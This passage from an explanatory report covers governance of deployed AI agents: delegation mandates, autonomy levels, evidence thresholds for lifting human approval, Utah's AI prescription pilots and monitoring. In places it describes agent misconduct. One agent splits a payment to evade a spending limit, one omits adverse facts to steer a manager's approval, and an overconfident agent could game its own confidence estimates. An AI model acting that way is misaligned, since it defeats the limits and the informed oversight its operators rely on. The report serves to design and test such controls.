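- Accountable acceptance: someone with the authority to do so accepts the remaining risk.

Each of the three has to be established separately. Even if the refund agent were right 99.5% of the time, the retailer would still have to check whether its payment provider lets software issue refunds, and its head of customer service would have to accept the cost of the errors.

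The evidence must also be about the agent itself, in the setting where it will be used. Owning an evaluation tool does not show that a firm's agent has passed an evaluation. Cuneo and colleagues ask organisations to rate each capability they need, such as access control or recovery after a failure, as sufficient, partially sufficient, absent or not yet demonstrated. In their fictional example, a bank's payment service already works well, but its connection to a new AI assistant is rated "not yet demonstrated", so the bank authorises only engineering and testing.

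AI-GRACE has five levels of authority. At level 0 the agent presents information, and at level 1 it recommends a course of action. At level 2 it acts, but a person approves each consequential action. At level 3 it carries out a defined class of actions without individual approval, and at level 4 it coordinates broader tasks under supervision. The fictional bank aims for level 2, with each client approving her own payments. She is better placed to approve them than the retailer's employee is to approve the retailer's, because she knows whom she meant to pay and the money is hers. Her approval covers one exact payee, amount, currency and date, and the agent needs a new one if any of these changes.

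Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, make a similar separation for agents at ExxonMobil, where they work. Reviewers first rate what a system can do, from C1 to C5. This rating caps the system's "allowed autonomy level", which runs from A1 to A5. The reviewers then lower the allowed level until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers must redesign the system.

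- A1: a person calls the agent to do a single task.
- A2: the agent recommends, and people act.
- A3: the agent carries out a workflow under supervision.
- A4: people set the goals and constraints but don't supervise the steps.
- A5: people set only the policies.

ExxonMobil deployed two systems one level below what they could do. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan and complete a repair by itself (C4), but it runs at A3 because a badly chosen repair job can corrupt other data. The second helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could act under supervision (C3), but it only advises (A2), partly because installing wrongly sized equipment in a well is hard to undo.

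However, an organisation can't answer Baumann's question by citing an A3 rating. At that level, a person may approve the agent's actions, or the agent may act without approval if someone can reverse its actions or limit their harm. The refund agent could therefore be at A3 both before and after the retailer stops requiring approval.

### Where exactly does the agent's authority end?

A level describes an agent's authority in general, but the agent also needs to know whether it may take a particular action. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, propose a "delegation envelope", the set of actions that an organisation has authorised in advance. An action is inside the envelope only if all four of these conditions hold:

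- it is what the person asked for;
- it rests on information the organisation accepts, such as the current policy and not last year's;
- the agent follows a permitted method;
- the agent has the authority to do it.

Often nobody can be certain that they hold, so Armesto and Kolb add a formula. In words, the agent may act when:

probability that all four conditions hold ≥ confidence required for an action this serious

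The more severe the action, the more confident the organisation must be that all four conditions hold. That confidence can be too low even when each condition is likely to hold. If each is 98% likely and the four are independent, the probability that all hold is 0.98⁴, or about 92%. If the retailer required 90% for an $80 refund and 99% for a $5,000 one, the agent could pay the first but would have to pass the second to a person.

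The weak point is the source of the probabilities, because an overconfident agent that estimates its own will give itself more authority. Armesto and Kolb accept that such estimates may be badly calibrated or gamed. Fixed rules are easier to check, and Armesto and Kolb use them in their example of an agent that rebooks business trips. If the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than $200, the agent may hold the fare on its own but not buy the ticket.

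An agent can also break a limit through a series of steps that are each permitted, so its permissions need to include rules for sequences of actions. One suggestion is to measure two error rates: the share of unauthorised actions that the agent carries out without asking, and the share of permitted cases that it passes to a person unnecessarily. The second rate is needed because an agent that escalates every case would score perfectly on the first but be of no use.

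### Which schemes have organisations tried?

| Scheme | What sets the agent's authority | Where routine approval ends | Use in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAIF | Four ratings, with promotion after a minimum number of cycles | Between Tiers 2 and 3 | None reported; an invented software team |
| AI-GRACE | Technical support, permission and accepted risk | Between levels 2 and 3 | None reported; a fictional bank |
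| Allowed autonomy levels | Capability sets a ceiling, and a risk review may lower it | Somewhere within A3 | Two systems at ExxonMobil |
| Delegation envelope | Four conditions for each action, stricter for serious ones | Wherever all four hold with enough confidence | None reported; a conceptual proposal |

Only the allowed autonomy levels have a reported use in practice, and the evidence for them is thin. Zheng and colleagues say the two deployments demonstrate that their framework manages risk effectively, but they give no figures for errors or incidents and no comparison with a system at a higher autonomy level. The deployments show only that reviewers could assign the levels and give sensible reasons.

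Both Bara and Cuneo et al. state that their schemes still need field testing. Armesto and Kolb illustrate theirs with two systems developed by Taller Technologies, where they are executives, and they don't claim these as independent evidence. A firm choosing among the four schemes can judge them only by their reasoning, but it can combine parts of them because they mostly address different parts of a mandate.

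### What do existing policies and guidance cover?

An organisation can check whether its policies already contain its agents' mandates by testing them against scenarios. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (Poudyal, 2026) shows how, using 133 public documents from five universities in Western Australia and 15 scenarios in five groups. Each group follows one activity through three steps, as AI first helps a person, then takes over a limited task and finally acts largely by itself. In one group, AI assists a student privately in a lecture, then attends class in her place and finally represents her in an appeal.

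Poudyal applied fifteen scenarios to each of five universities, giving 75 cases. For each case, Poudyal checked whether the documents set out a route to an accountable decision, including who decides, on what criteria, by what procedure and with what safeguards. Poudyal called a case "indeterminate" if an essential part of the route was missing, however good the rest was.

| What the AI system does | Documents give a route to a decision | Indeterminate |
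|---|---|---|
| Helps a person | 16 | 9 |
| Takes over a limited task | 4 | 21 |
| Acts largely by itself | 0 | 25 |
| All cases | 20 | 55 (73.3%) |

The documents never directly contradicted each other, and they always named someone who might be responsible. But in 50 cases they named only a general role, without adequate criteria or a process for deciding. An organisation can therefore fill in the "owner" row without making clear what the owner should decide or how.

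These results describe universities' public documents, not how universities would behave, and a university may have internal procedures that would settle some of the 55 cases. Poudyal also wrote and scored all the cases alone and set a deliberately strict standard. The 21 indeterminate cases of limited delegation are probably a more urgent problem than the result for autonomous AI, since a university may reasonably have no procedure yet for software that argues a student's appeal.

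The method is easy to copy. The retailer could write three cases: one in which the agent drafts a reply about a refund, one in which it pays a $60 claim, and one in which it offers an angry customer a discount that no policy mentions. Someone who didn't write the policies would then check whether they state who decides each case and how. The first case without an answer shows where the written policies fall short.

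Singapore has published general guidance for organisations that deploy agents. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the government launched in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out. It covers four areas:

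- Assessing and limiting risks in advance. A deployer should decide which uses are suitable and set limits and permissions for each agent. Kok (2026), in *Singapore's Framework For Agentic AI Systems*, gives the example of a fixed procedure that the agent must follow instead of choosing every step itself.
- Making people meaningfully accountable. This includes defining the checkpoints at which a person must approve an action.
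- Technical controls. Computer Weekly's *Singapore debuts world’s first governance framework for agentic AI* lists baseline tests and continuous monitoring among the recommendations.
- Responsible use. People should know when they are dealing with an agent, and those who oversee one need training.

IMDA considers it impractical at scale for humans to oversee every agent workflow continuously, so it limits approval to selected checkpoints. Josephine Teo, the minister responsible, said it was "too early" to settle how liability for an agent's errors should work, but that companies must assign internal roles and responsibilities (The Business Times, *Singapore unveils new framework to rein in risks of autonomous AI agents*).

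Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the May 2026 update to the framework added case studies and advice on third-party agents, multi-agent systems and automation bias. In October IMDA announced a guide to testing agents and an accreditation scheme for firms that test AI, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026). A deployer that followed all this would have much of a mandate. But guidance for every kind of organisation can hardly set the error rate at which a particular retailer should remove a particular checkpoint, so the retailer has to choose that rate itself.

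### A one-page mandate for the refund agent

All figures in this mandate are illustrative.

| Part | The refund agent |
|---|---|
| Class of decisions | Once it meets the threshold, the agent may pay or refuse claims of up to $100 per order when the order and carrier records settle the claim. A person decides all other claims, including those for missing parcels that the carrier lists as delivered. |
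| Harm and reversibility | A wrong payment costs up to $100, which the retailer will rarely recover. After a wrong refusal, staff can pay the customer within a day of her complaint, but she may not shop here again. |
| Evidence threshold | No more than 1% of decisions in this class are wrong, and no money goes to the wrong person. Staff judge a random sample, deciding each case before they see the agent's answer. |
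| Monitoring | Staff check a random 20% of decisions within one working day. Finance compares the agent's log with the actual payments every night. |
| Escalation | The duty manager gets a call if more than 2% of a day's sample is wrong or payouts reach twice the usual daily total. She decides within 30 minutes whether to suspend the agent. A named deputy covers her absence. |
| Owner | The head of customer service, by name. He has signed the mandate and can tighten the limits or suspend the agent. |
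| Withdrawal | Approval returns at once if the agent pays the wrong person or exceeds a limit, if nobody checks the daily sample, or if the retailer changes the model, its instructions or the refund policy. Any employee on the refund desk can suspend the agent. The mandate expires after six months. |

The starting sample and the rule that any employee can suspend the agent come from Bara. Cuneo and colleagues also call for reassessment when the model or other parts of the system change, and for a new decision before the agent gets more authority. The retailer should calculate before the trial how many decisions staff must check for a result of 1% to be meaningful.

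The agent gets 2% of all refunds wrong, so for now a person approves every one. The retailer still passes the readiness test on paper, because it can state what would allow it to lift this requirement. Writing the mandate may even help it do so sooner. If most of the 20 daily errors concern parcels that the carrier lists as delivered, the agent may already get fewer than 1% of the simpler claims wrong, and the retailer would not have noticed while it counted all refunds together.

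### How can an organisation check that a mandate is real?

One check is to reconstruct a past run. Someone outside the refund team picks a payment from last month and gives the staff an hour to show:

- what the customer asked for and which records the agent read;
- which versions of the model, its instructions and the mandate applied that day;
- which limits the software checked before paying;
- how much money left the account, and who received it;
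- who could have stopped the payment.

Staff should take the refund amount from the payment system, not the agent's log. Cuneo and colleagues distinguish an agent's account of what it did from the authoritative record of what happened. If a connection times out after a payment has gone through, the agent may record a failure and pay again. Its log would then show one refund when the customer received two. The exercise also fails if the answers depend on one engineer's memory of that week. Staff need to explain only what the agent did and whether the mandate allowed it, not the model's inner reasoning.

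The other check concerns the limits. An instruction in the agent's prompt not to pay more than $100 relies on the model following it every time, whereas a cap in the payment system works even when the model doesn't. In a test copy of the system, an engineer can use the agent's own credentials to request:

- a refund of $101;
- five refunds of $100 on one $500 order;
- the same refund twice;
- a refund to a card that didn't pay for the order.

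She should send these requests straight to the payment system, not through the model. If she asks the agent to make them and it declines, she learns that it followed its instructions that time, but not whether the payment system has a cap.

The five refunds are based on a similar test in Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?*, in which an agent gets round a $1,000 limit by splitting a $5,000 payment into five transfers, each of which passes the check. Forrester says some vendors offer a remedy that ties payments to a single invoice, so that splitting them no longer helps. The retailer could do the same by capping the total refunded on each order number. A customer with five fraudulent orders would still get through, so the retailer may also want a cap per customer.

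Forrester also warns that an agent can undermine an approval by leaving out information. In its example, an agent recommends a supplier for its low price, fast delivery and existing relationship with the firm, but omits a lawsuit and a failed quality audit. The manager reasonably approves the supplier based on what she has seen. When the refund agent passes a case to a person, that person's screen should therefore load the customer's earlier claims directly from the database instead of relying on the agent's summary.

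### Won't the mandates become paperwork?

The five universities had 133 relevant documents between them, but these left most of the test cases unsettled. Bara concedes that some teams will ignore HAIF under pressure, and that they may drop the checks on reviewers first. AI-GRACE's minimum record has nine parts, from a register of legal obligations to a log of what later projects may reuse. That seems reasonable for a bank's payment assistant but excessive for an agent that tidies meeting notes.

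Length is the easier problem. Cuneo and colleagues let organisations keep the nine parts in systems they already have, and the refund agent's mandate fits on one page. For a business with 28 agents, the average in Jitterbit's survey, reviewing each agent twice a year at two hours a review would take 112 hours, about as many as one careful reviewer of refunds works in four weeks.

Making sure that the page affects what the agent does is harder. Armesto and Kolb argue that approval rules, permissions and audit trails should be part of the running system, "not adjacent paperwork". The refund agent's $100 cap, nightly comparison and expiry date can all be built into the system. If the agent's credentials expire on the same day as the mandate, someone has to reread the mandate. Part of the mandate will always depend on people, because software can't decide how much harm is acceptable or make an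 owner take the role seriously.

A firm can look for signs that nobody uses its mandates. If no agent has been refused authority, had its limits tightened or lost its permission in a year, the agents may be very good or the mandates may be unused. The second explanation is more likely if staff also can't reconstruct a refund from last month.

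## How much evidence justifies lifting approval?

The refund agent's mandate allows it to act alone on simple claims once no more than 1% of its decisions are wrong and no money goes to the wrong person. Both conditions omit the number of decisions staff have to check. An agent that has paid the right person 20 times in a row meets the second condition, but few people would trust it on that record. The retailer can calculate how many decisions would be enough once it decides how much harm it will tolerate.

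### How much harm is tolerable?

Suppose 400 of the retailer's 1,000 daily refund decisions are simple claims (an illustrative figure, like all those about the retailer). The serious error is paying the wrong person, which costs $150 on average, counting the lost money, the staff time and the customer's lost goodwill. If the retailer can accept losing $300 a day in this way, the highest rate of serious errors it can accept is:

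$300 ÷ (400 × $150) = 0.5%

The retailer can judge whether $300 is reasonable by comparing it with the cost of approval. Reviewing 400 claims at two minutes each takes 2.2 reviewers and costs $444 a day, about $355 more than checking a random 20% afterwards, which costs $89. At an error rate of 0.5%, even an approver who stopped every serious error would save only $300 a day, so the retailer would be better off without approval.

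If each serious error cost $5,000, the same $300 a day would allow an error rate of only 0.015%, or one error in about 6,700 decisions. Some harm is also hard to price. A refund notice sent to a stranger may reveal the address of a customer who had no say in the retailer's budget. The formula can't determine how much of this harm is acceptable, so the agent's owner has to decide and should write down why.

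### How many clean cases are enough?

Let *p* be the share of the agent's decisions that contain a serious error. If the cases are independent, the chance that *n* cases in a row contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The retailer wants *n* to be large enough that an agent with an unacceptable error rate would have at most a 5% chance of such a clean run:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

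*n* ≈ 3 ÷ *p*, or *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

By the rule of three, the retailer needs 3 ÷ 0.005 = 600 cases without a serious error to be 95% confident that the rate of such errors is below 0.5%. Twenty clean payments show only that the rate is below about 14%, with the same confidence. For the $5,000 errors, the retailer would need 20,000 clean cases.

Here, "95% confident" means that an agent at or above the limit would pass the test no more than one time in 20. It does not mean that an agent that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough. That 5% risk is a choice, and a retailer that wanted to cut it to 1% would need about 920 clean cases.

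If the retailer checks more cases, the agent can make a serious error and still pass. The table's last column gives the chance that a very good agent, with a true serious-error rate of 0.1%, passes.

| Serious errors allowed | Cases needed | Chance that the very good agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 55% |
| 1 | 950 | 75% |
| 2 | 1,260 | 87% |

The 600-case test is shorter, but it fails this agent almost half the time, even though the agent is five times better than it needs to be. The 1,260-case test is less likely to fail such a good agent. The retailer has to choose between them before the trial starts. If it began with 600 cases, extended the trial to 950 after one error and then to 1,260 after a second, an agent with a true error rate of 0.5% would pass about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

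The same 1,260 cases can test the mandate's other condition, that no more than 1% of decisions are wrong in any way. To be 95% confident that the agent meets it, staff must find no more than six wrong decisions, just under 0.5% of the sample. An agent that got 1% of the sample wrong would meet the mandate's wording, but its true error rate could easily be higher. The mandate should therefore say "at most six wrong decisions in 1,260, of which at most two are serious".

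If deciding a refund from scratch takes five minutes, 1,260 cases take 105 hours, or about $3,500 in wages. Lifting approval saves $355 a day, so the retailer would recover that cost in ten working days.

### Why do approval records understate errors?

The retailer has months of approval records and may be tempted to count those instead of running a trial. But a record shows only the errors that a reviewer noticed. If reviewers catch a share *c* of serious errors, the recorded rate is *c* × *p*, and the number of clean cases needed becomes:

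*n* ≈ 3 ÷ (*c* × *p*)

Reviewers who notice half of the serious errors would have to approve about 1,200 cases without finding one. At the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's experiment, they would have to approve about 4,400. The retailer can estimate its own reviewers' catch rate by planting errors, but that estimate also has a margin of error. If the estimate is 50% but the true rate could be as low as 40%, the cautious figure is 1,500 cases.

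More approvals don't fill every gap in the evidence, because reviewers don't miss errors at random. Suppose the agent sometimes pays a customer's old account after she has changed her bank details, and the approval screen never shows the change. Reviewers will catch none of these errors, so the approval record will never reveal them, however long it gets. Reviewers could still have an average catch rate of 50% across all errors.

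### Independent re-checking and shadow running

In independent re-checking, a second person takes a random sample of past decisions and decides each one again from the original records, without seeing what the agent or the approver decided. The retailer can start this immediately, using refunds it has already paid.

In shadow running, the agent and a person both decide every case, and the customer gets the person's decision. The person doesn't see the agent's answer, so they aren't anchored by it, and the agent's mistakes don't affect customers. Shadow running would also supply the trial that HAIF lacks for high-consequence work.

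Shadow running is expensive, since people do all the work they would do without an agent. It also tests only the agent's decisions, not what happens when it acts on them. For example, a payment connection that times out and pays twice won't be discovered while the agent isn't making payments. So the retailer would still need a short period of real payments under approval, with the payment system's cap switched on.

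Neither method proves that the person was right. If staff and the agent disagree on 5% of the 1,260 cases, an independent reviewer has to determine the correct decision in those 63 cases and which errors were serious. That reviewer should also check a sample of the cases on which they agreed, because both can misread the refund policy in the same way.

Even a perfect agent can fall short on a simple agreement score. If two experienced employees agree with each other on only 95% of claims, an agent can't agree with both of them 99.5% of the time. This is a weakness in Degges's suggestion that firms watch the score approach 100%.

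### The Digital Apprentice's promotion rule

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose a rule for promoting an agent one skill at a time. The agent first only observes. It then writes drafts in a sandbox, proposes outputs that a person approves before they take effect and finally acts alone. Starting sandbox work requires only a person's authorisation after a period of observation. Every later promotion follows these steps:

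1. Divide the agent's outputs for the skill into consecutive, non-overlapping windows of equal size.
2. Calculate the correction rate for each window, meaning the share of outputs that a person had to correct.
3. Check that the latest rate is lower than the rate three windows earlier.
4. Check that the latest rate is also no higher than a fixed cap.
5. If the organisation has a validated tool for scoring quality, check that enough outputs in the window reach the required score.
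6. Have a person explicitly authorise the promotion, and record it.

Suppose the retailer uses windows of 200 refunds and a cap of 1%. The correction rates in four successive windows are 4%, 3%, 2.5% and 1%. The agent meets steps 3 and 4, so the head of customer service can promote it, but he can also refuse because the numbers only make the agent eligible. Demotion is automatic if the correction rate gets too high or the agent faces cases that are too unfamiliar, and the agent then has to earn a new authorisation.

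The separate windows keep old mistakes from counting against an agent that has since improved, and keep old successes from hiding a decline. But step 3 requires the correction rate to fall, so an agent with no corrections in any of the four windows can't be promoted, because its rate can't go any lower. The windows may also be too small. The 1% in the example is two corrections in 200 refunds, which is compatible with a true rate of about 3%. Weber and Taneja don't give a window size or a cap, so a firm would have to calculate both.

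They acknowledge that a correction rate may be low because the reviewer has stopped checking, and they recommend planting errors periodically. But the promotion formula doesn't include the share of planted errors that the reviewer catches, so a careless reviewer still makes the agent look ready.

Weber and Taneja, who work at the company Pheo, tested other parts of their system. One AI model answered 40 to 60 prompts per condition, and another scored the answers. Adding structured material on a professional's methods raised the average score from 0.717 to 0.957. When the topic changed, the score fell to 0.930, and a different way of generating answers restored it. The test gives no evidence that agents promoted under the rule perform well, because no agent earned a promotion in it and the scores came from before any person had checked the outputs.

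### The Bayesian delegation policy

Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, replaces promotion with a sliding scale. An organisation combines the AI system's recommendation with one from a reference process that it has validated independently:

decision = *α* × AI recommendation + (1 − *α*) × reference recommendation

If the agent recommends a partial refund of $80 and the retailer's standard rules give $40, the customer gets $50 when *α* is 0.25. At *α* = 0 the organisation ignores the agent, and at *α* = 1 it delegates fully. The policy sets a new *α* for each decision.

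It starts with a belief about conditions that nobody can observe directly. Suppose the retailer thinks there is a 15% chance that it is in the middle of a wave of fraud, and the agent's reading of today's claims puts the chance at 60%. Bayes' rule multiplies the two probabilities for each possibility and rescales the results:

(0.15 × 0.60) ÷ (0.15 × 0.60 + 0.85 × 0.40) = 21%

The policy then measures how uncertain this belief is, how sharply it has just changed and how bad the consequences could be. Dixon combines these into a measure called Belief-at-Risk. The policy chooses the *α* with the best expected result over time, after penalties for operational risk, for departing from the reference process and for the cost of intervening. It multiplies the penalty for Belief-at-Risk by *α*, so uncertainty counts against the agent in proportion to how much the organisation relies on it.

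Dixon's policy treats the model's stated confidence and its validated reliability as separate quantities. He holds that trust should depend mainly on evidence validated from outside, not on what the model reports about itself. If past checks found a refund agent right 95% of the time, it gets no extra authority for reporting 99% confidence in every decision. Dixon includes robustness to changes in stated confidence among the policy's properties and tests it in simulations. But he designed the policy to work this way, so the simulations don't show that validated accuracy predicts performance better than stated confidence does.

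Dixon used simulations and a replay of historical market data to compare the policy with five simpler ones, including a fixed level of delegation, a confidence threshold and rules modelled on US banking guidance. When the AI system was persistently poor, a simpler policy that moves back towards the reference process did best. Dixon's policy scored highest when the AI system was fragile, improving or good. The score was "governance utility", which his policy is built to maximise, so it had an advantage over the simpler rules. He describes its investment performance only as competitive.

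The policy suits investment better than refunds. A fund can make a trade at a quarter of the weight the agent proposes, but the retailer can't pay a quarter of a refund when it has to decide whether the customer's claim is valid. Someone must also set the size of every penalty, which means deciding again, less visibly, how much harm is tolerable.

### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Utah has set a threshold in advance for a decision with much higher stakes. The state allows the company Doctronic to run an AI system that renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs, mostly for chronic conditions. The system can't write a new prescription, change a dose or renew a prescription for a controlled substance.

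The threshold has changed. The signed contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), required a physician to review renewals for the first 250 patients before the renewals reached a pharmacy, whatever drugs the patients took. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the requirement was 250 renewals per medication category. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* now confirms the stricter version and describes it as an amendment. Each medication group advances only after 250 prescriptions within that group, and only if the office approves.

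The contract's second phase covers the next 1,000 patients. The AI system sends their renewals straight to the pharmacy, and physicians review every one afterwards. In the third phase, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month. The second phase is a useful halfway point because a physician who finds a bad renewal the next day can still call the patient, whereas the retailer can rarely recover a refund.

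By the rule of three, 250 renewals without a serious error would show that the error rate is below 1.2%. Another 1,000 without one would lower that limit to 0.24%. Whether 1.2% is good enough depends on the drug. Alan Smith, who chairs the state's medical licensing board, points out in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that the list includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops internal bleeding. The office says it requires more evidence when the risk is higher, yet it applies the same 250-renewal requirement to blood thinners and eye drops. It has also managed some of the risk by removing two drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

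#### What counts as passing?

Doctronic's contract names agreement with physicians as a benchmark but sets no pass mark. In April 2026 the Utah Department of Commerce said in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the system must demonstrate "consistent safety" before it advances, which is not much more specific. Utah's later agreements set numerical thresholds. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Even these thresholds leave some doubt, because four disagreements in 250 would pass but are compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 3.6%.

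Doctronic's own results would fall well short of Legion's mark. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended and wanted more information about the rest. A second physician then reviewed those, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate. When the system declined to renew and referred the case to a physician, 31% of the referrals were overly cautious.

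The 97% is a lenient measure. The second physician saw only the cases in which the first had not agreed, so her review could only raise the score. Nobody checked whether the first physician had wrongly accepted any renewals. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged each case from information the AI system had gathered, so they could easily have missed a question it failed to ask. In a letter about the trial, the American College of Physicians argues that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe for independent use.

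The State of Utah can reasonably defend the 91% agreement rate, because its slides report that clinicians agreed with the AI system about as often as with each other. A target near 100% may therefore be unattainable. The state also had each disagreement rated for risk. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that, about three months in, no disagreement had been rated above "minor-to-moderate" and nobody had reported a serious safety incident. These ratings are a better basis for a threshold than the agreement rate, though they too began with Doctronic's analysis. The state has since started an independent review of the data.

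A newer trial sets separate standards for serious errors and ordinary disagreement. Nolla Health's AI system prescribes acne creams, and the office requires it to agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and to miss no "hard stops", conditions such as pregnancy that must block a prescription. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that physicians check prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients. If only ten of those patients had a hard stop, the system could catch all ten and still have a true miss rate of one in four. The strength of the evidence on serious errors therefore depends on how many patients had a hard stop, which may be far fewer than the total.

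#### Where the trial stands

The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in July 2026 that Doctronic's system was still in its first phase, with physicians reviewing every order, but that the company expected to automate renewals soon. The contract's first term ended in October 2026, and the office says continuing required a new decision. HealthDay wrote in November that the state had kept the programme, but didn't say whether any medication group had advanced. Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state is now also bringing in outside evaluators.

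The delay is some evidence that Utah treats the threshold as binding. According to the office, a pilot that misses a benchmark does not advance. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania still thinks the state started too early and should have required data on refills before the launch. The company's main published study compared diagnoses in 500 telehealth consultations, which is a different task from refills. Physician review in the first phase partly answers his objection because patients aren't relying on the AI system alone, but only to the extent that the physicians catch its errors.

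### What can't a clean record show?

The first limit is that no realistic trial can rule out very rare failures. Ruling out one that occurs once in a million decisions would require about three million clean cases, which would take the retailer more than 20 years at 400 simple claims a day. If such a failure could ruin the business, the retailer has to prevent it by other means. For example, if a refund agent has no permission to delete the customer database, the retailer doesn't need trial evidence that the agent won't delete it.

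The calculation also assumes that cases are independent. Suppose staff check refunds in batches of ten from the same product and carrier, and errors within a batch are correlated. The standard adjustment divides the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the batch size and *r* the correlation. With a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 2.8, so 600 cases provide about as much evidence as 214 independent ones. Staff can avoid this problem by sampling individual claims at random over several weeks.

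Even a random sample represents only the weeks it covers. A trial in March is weak evidence about December, when more customers return gifts. Lifting approval can also change the claims customers submit. Once they learn that software pays claims under $100 within seconds, some will submit more claims for $95.

Attackers are a harder problem, because they choose their cases. An agent may pay the wrong person in only 0.1% of ordinary claims but in every claim that contains a particular forged delivery notice. A fraudster who finds this flaw will use it repeatedly, and the 0.1% rate will no longer predict how often the agent pays the wrong person. In Doctronic's trial, the state reported no serious incidents among patients, but outside testers who attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities. The office concluded that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical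 users. That may well be true, but it doesn't establish what an attacker could do. The retailer should have someone try to defraud the agent before it lifts approval, and should cap the loss from a successful fraud.

### What should restart the count?

An agent's track record applies to a particular version. If the vendor replaces the model, the new one may be better on average but still fail on claims that the old one handled well. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describes a commentary by Michelle Mello of Stanford, who warns that vendors may significantly change a tool after adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians found many of its refusals too cautious. That might help patients, but the tuned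 system would be less cautious than the one the physicians reviewed.

| Change | What happens to the count |
|---|---|
| The vendor or retailer changes the model, its instructions or its tools | It restarts for every class of decision |
| Developers fix the agent after an error | It restarts, because the earlier cases tested the unfixed version |
| The refund policy changes | It restarts for the claims affected |
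| The retailer raises the $100 limit or adds a new type of claim | The new claims get their own count, starting from zero |
| The mix of claims changes markedly | Staff check a fresh sample of the claims that have become more common |
| Reviewers turn out to catch fewer errors than assumed | The cases still count, but the retailer recalculates what they show |

Restarting needn't take as long as the original trial. Staff have already settled the right answers to 1,260 claims, so the retailer can test a new version on them in an afternoon. If it makes more than two serious errors or more than six errors in total, the retailer can reject it without a shadow run. A pass is weaker evidence, because the claims are getting old and developers may have adjusted the agent until it got them right. The retailer should therefore withhold some of the claims from the developers and add new ones from a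 short shadow run. It also needs a contract that stops the vendor from changing the model without notice, or it won't know when to restart.

Some agents handle too few cases to ever build a sufficient track record. An agent that renews two supplier contracts a week would take almost six years to reach 600 cases, and its model would almost certainly change before then. A firm could gather evidence faster by testing the agent on old contracts whose results it knows. If it has too few of those, it should say that a track record can't justify lifting approval for this decision, instead of calling the approval requirement temporary.

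## How do monitoring and escalation work once approval is lifted?

Suppose the refund agent passes its trial and the retailer stops requiring approval for simple claims of up to $100. The business has also grown, so the agent now decides 1,000 such claims a day. (All figures about the retailer are illustrative.) The trial showed only how the agent performed on earlier claims, so the retailer now needs monitoring to notice when performance changes and escalation to get any problem to someone who can act on it.

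### What happens between an error and a response?

One Monday, a faulty software update brings back the old bank details of customers who have changed accounts. The agent starts paying some refunds into the wrong accounts, and the rate of serious errors rises from 0.1% to 2%. The retailer responds in seven steps, each of which depends on something it decided beforehand.

| Step | At the refund desk | What the retailer must fix beforehand |
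|---|---|---|
| Record the action | The system stores each refund, the records the agent read and the version that made the decision | Which details to keep, for how long, and who is barred from editing them |
| Check it against limits | Software blocks refunds above $100 and duplicates | The limits, and what happens to a blocked refund |
| Sample the results | Staff decide a random selection of claims again from the original records | The sample size, the deadline and what counts as a serious error |
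| Raise an alarm | The sample contains too many errors | How many is too many |
| Route it to a person | The duty manager gets a call | Her name, her deputy, her authority and her time limit |
| Pause or reverse | She suspends the agent and recalls what payments she can | A switch that staff have tested, and a list of actions they can undo |
| Restore approval | Staff approve every refund again | Enough trained reviewers, and the evidence needed to lift approval again |

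Each of Monday's wrong payments is for the right amount and goes to an account on file, so the limits don't stop any of them and they have to be caught by checking the sample.

Anthropic uses a much larger version of this sequence for the agents that do its own research and engineering. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform in August 2026. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. That month it blocked more than 21,000 of over a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Another monitor examines the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reach a person.

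Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic judges this system by its coverage, latency and escalation rate. None of these measures the share of harmful actions that the monitor catches. A low number of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses many harmful ones. The 50 transcripts that people read are the worst ones only if the software has ranked them correctly.

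### How many refunds should staff audit?

At an error rate of 2%, about 20 of Monday's 1,000 refunds go to the wrong account. If staff audit a random 50 that day, the chance that they see at least one of these errors is:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64%

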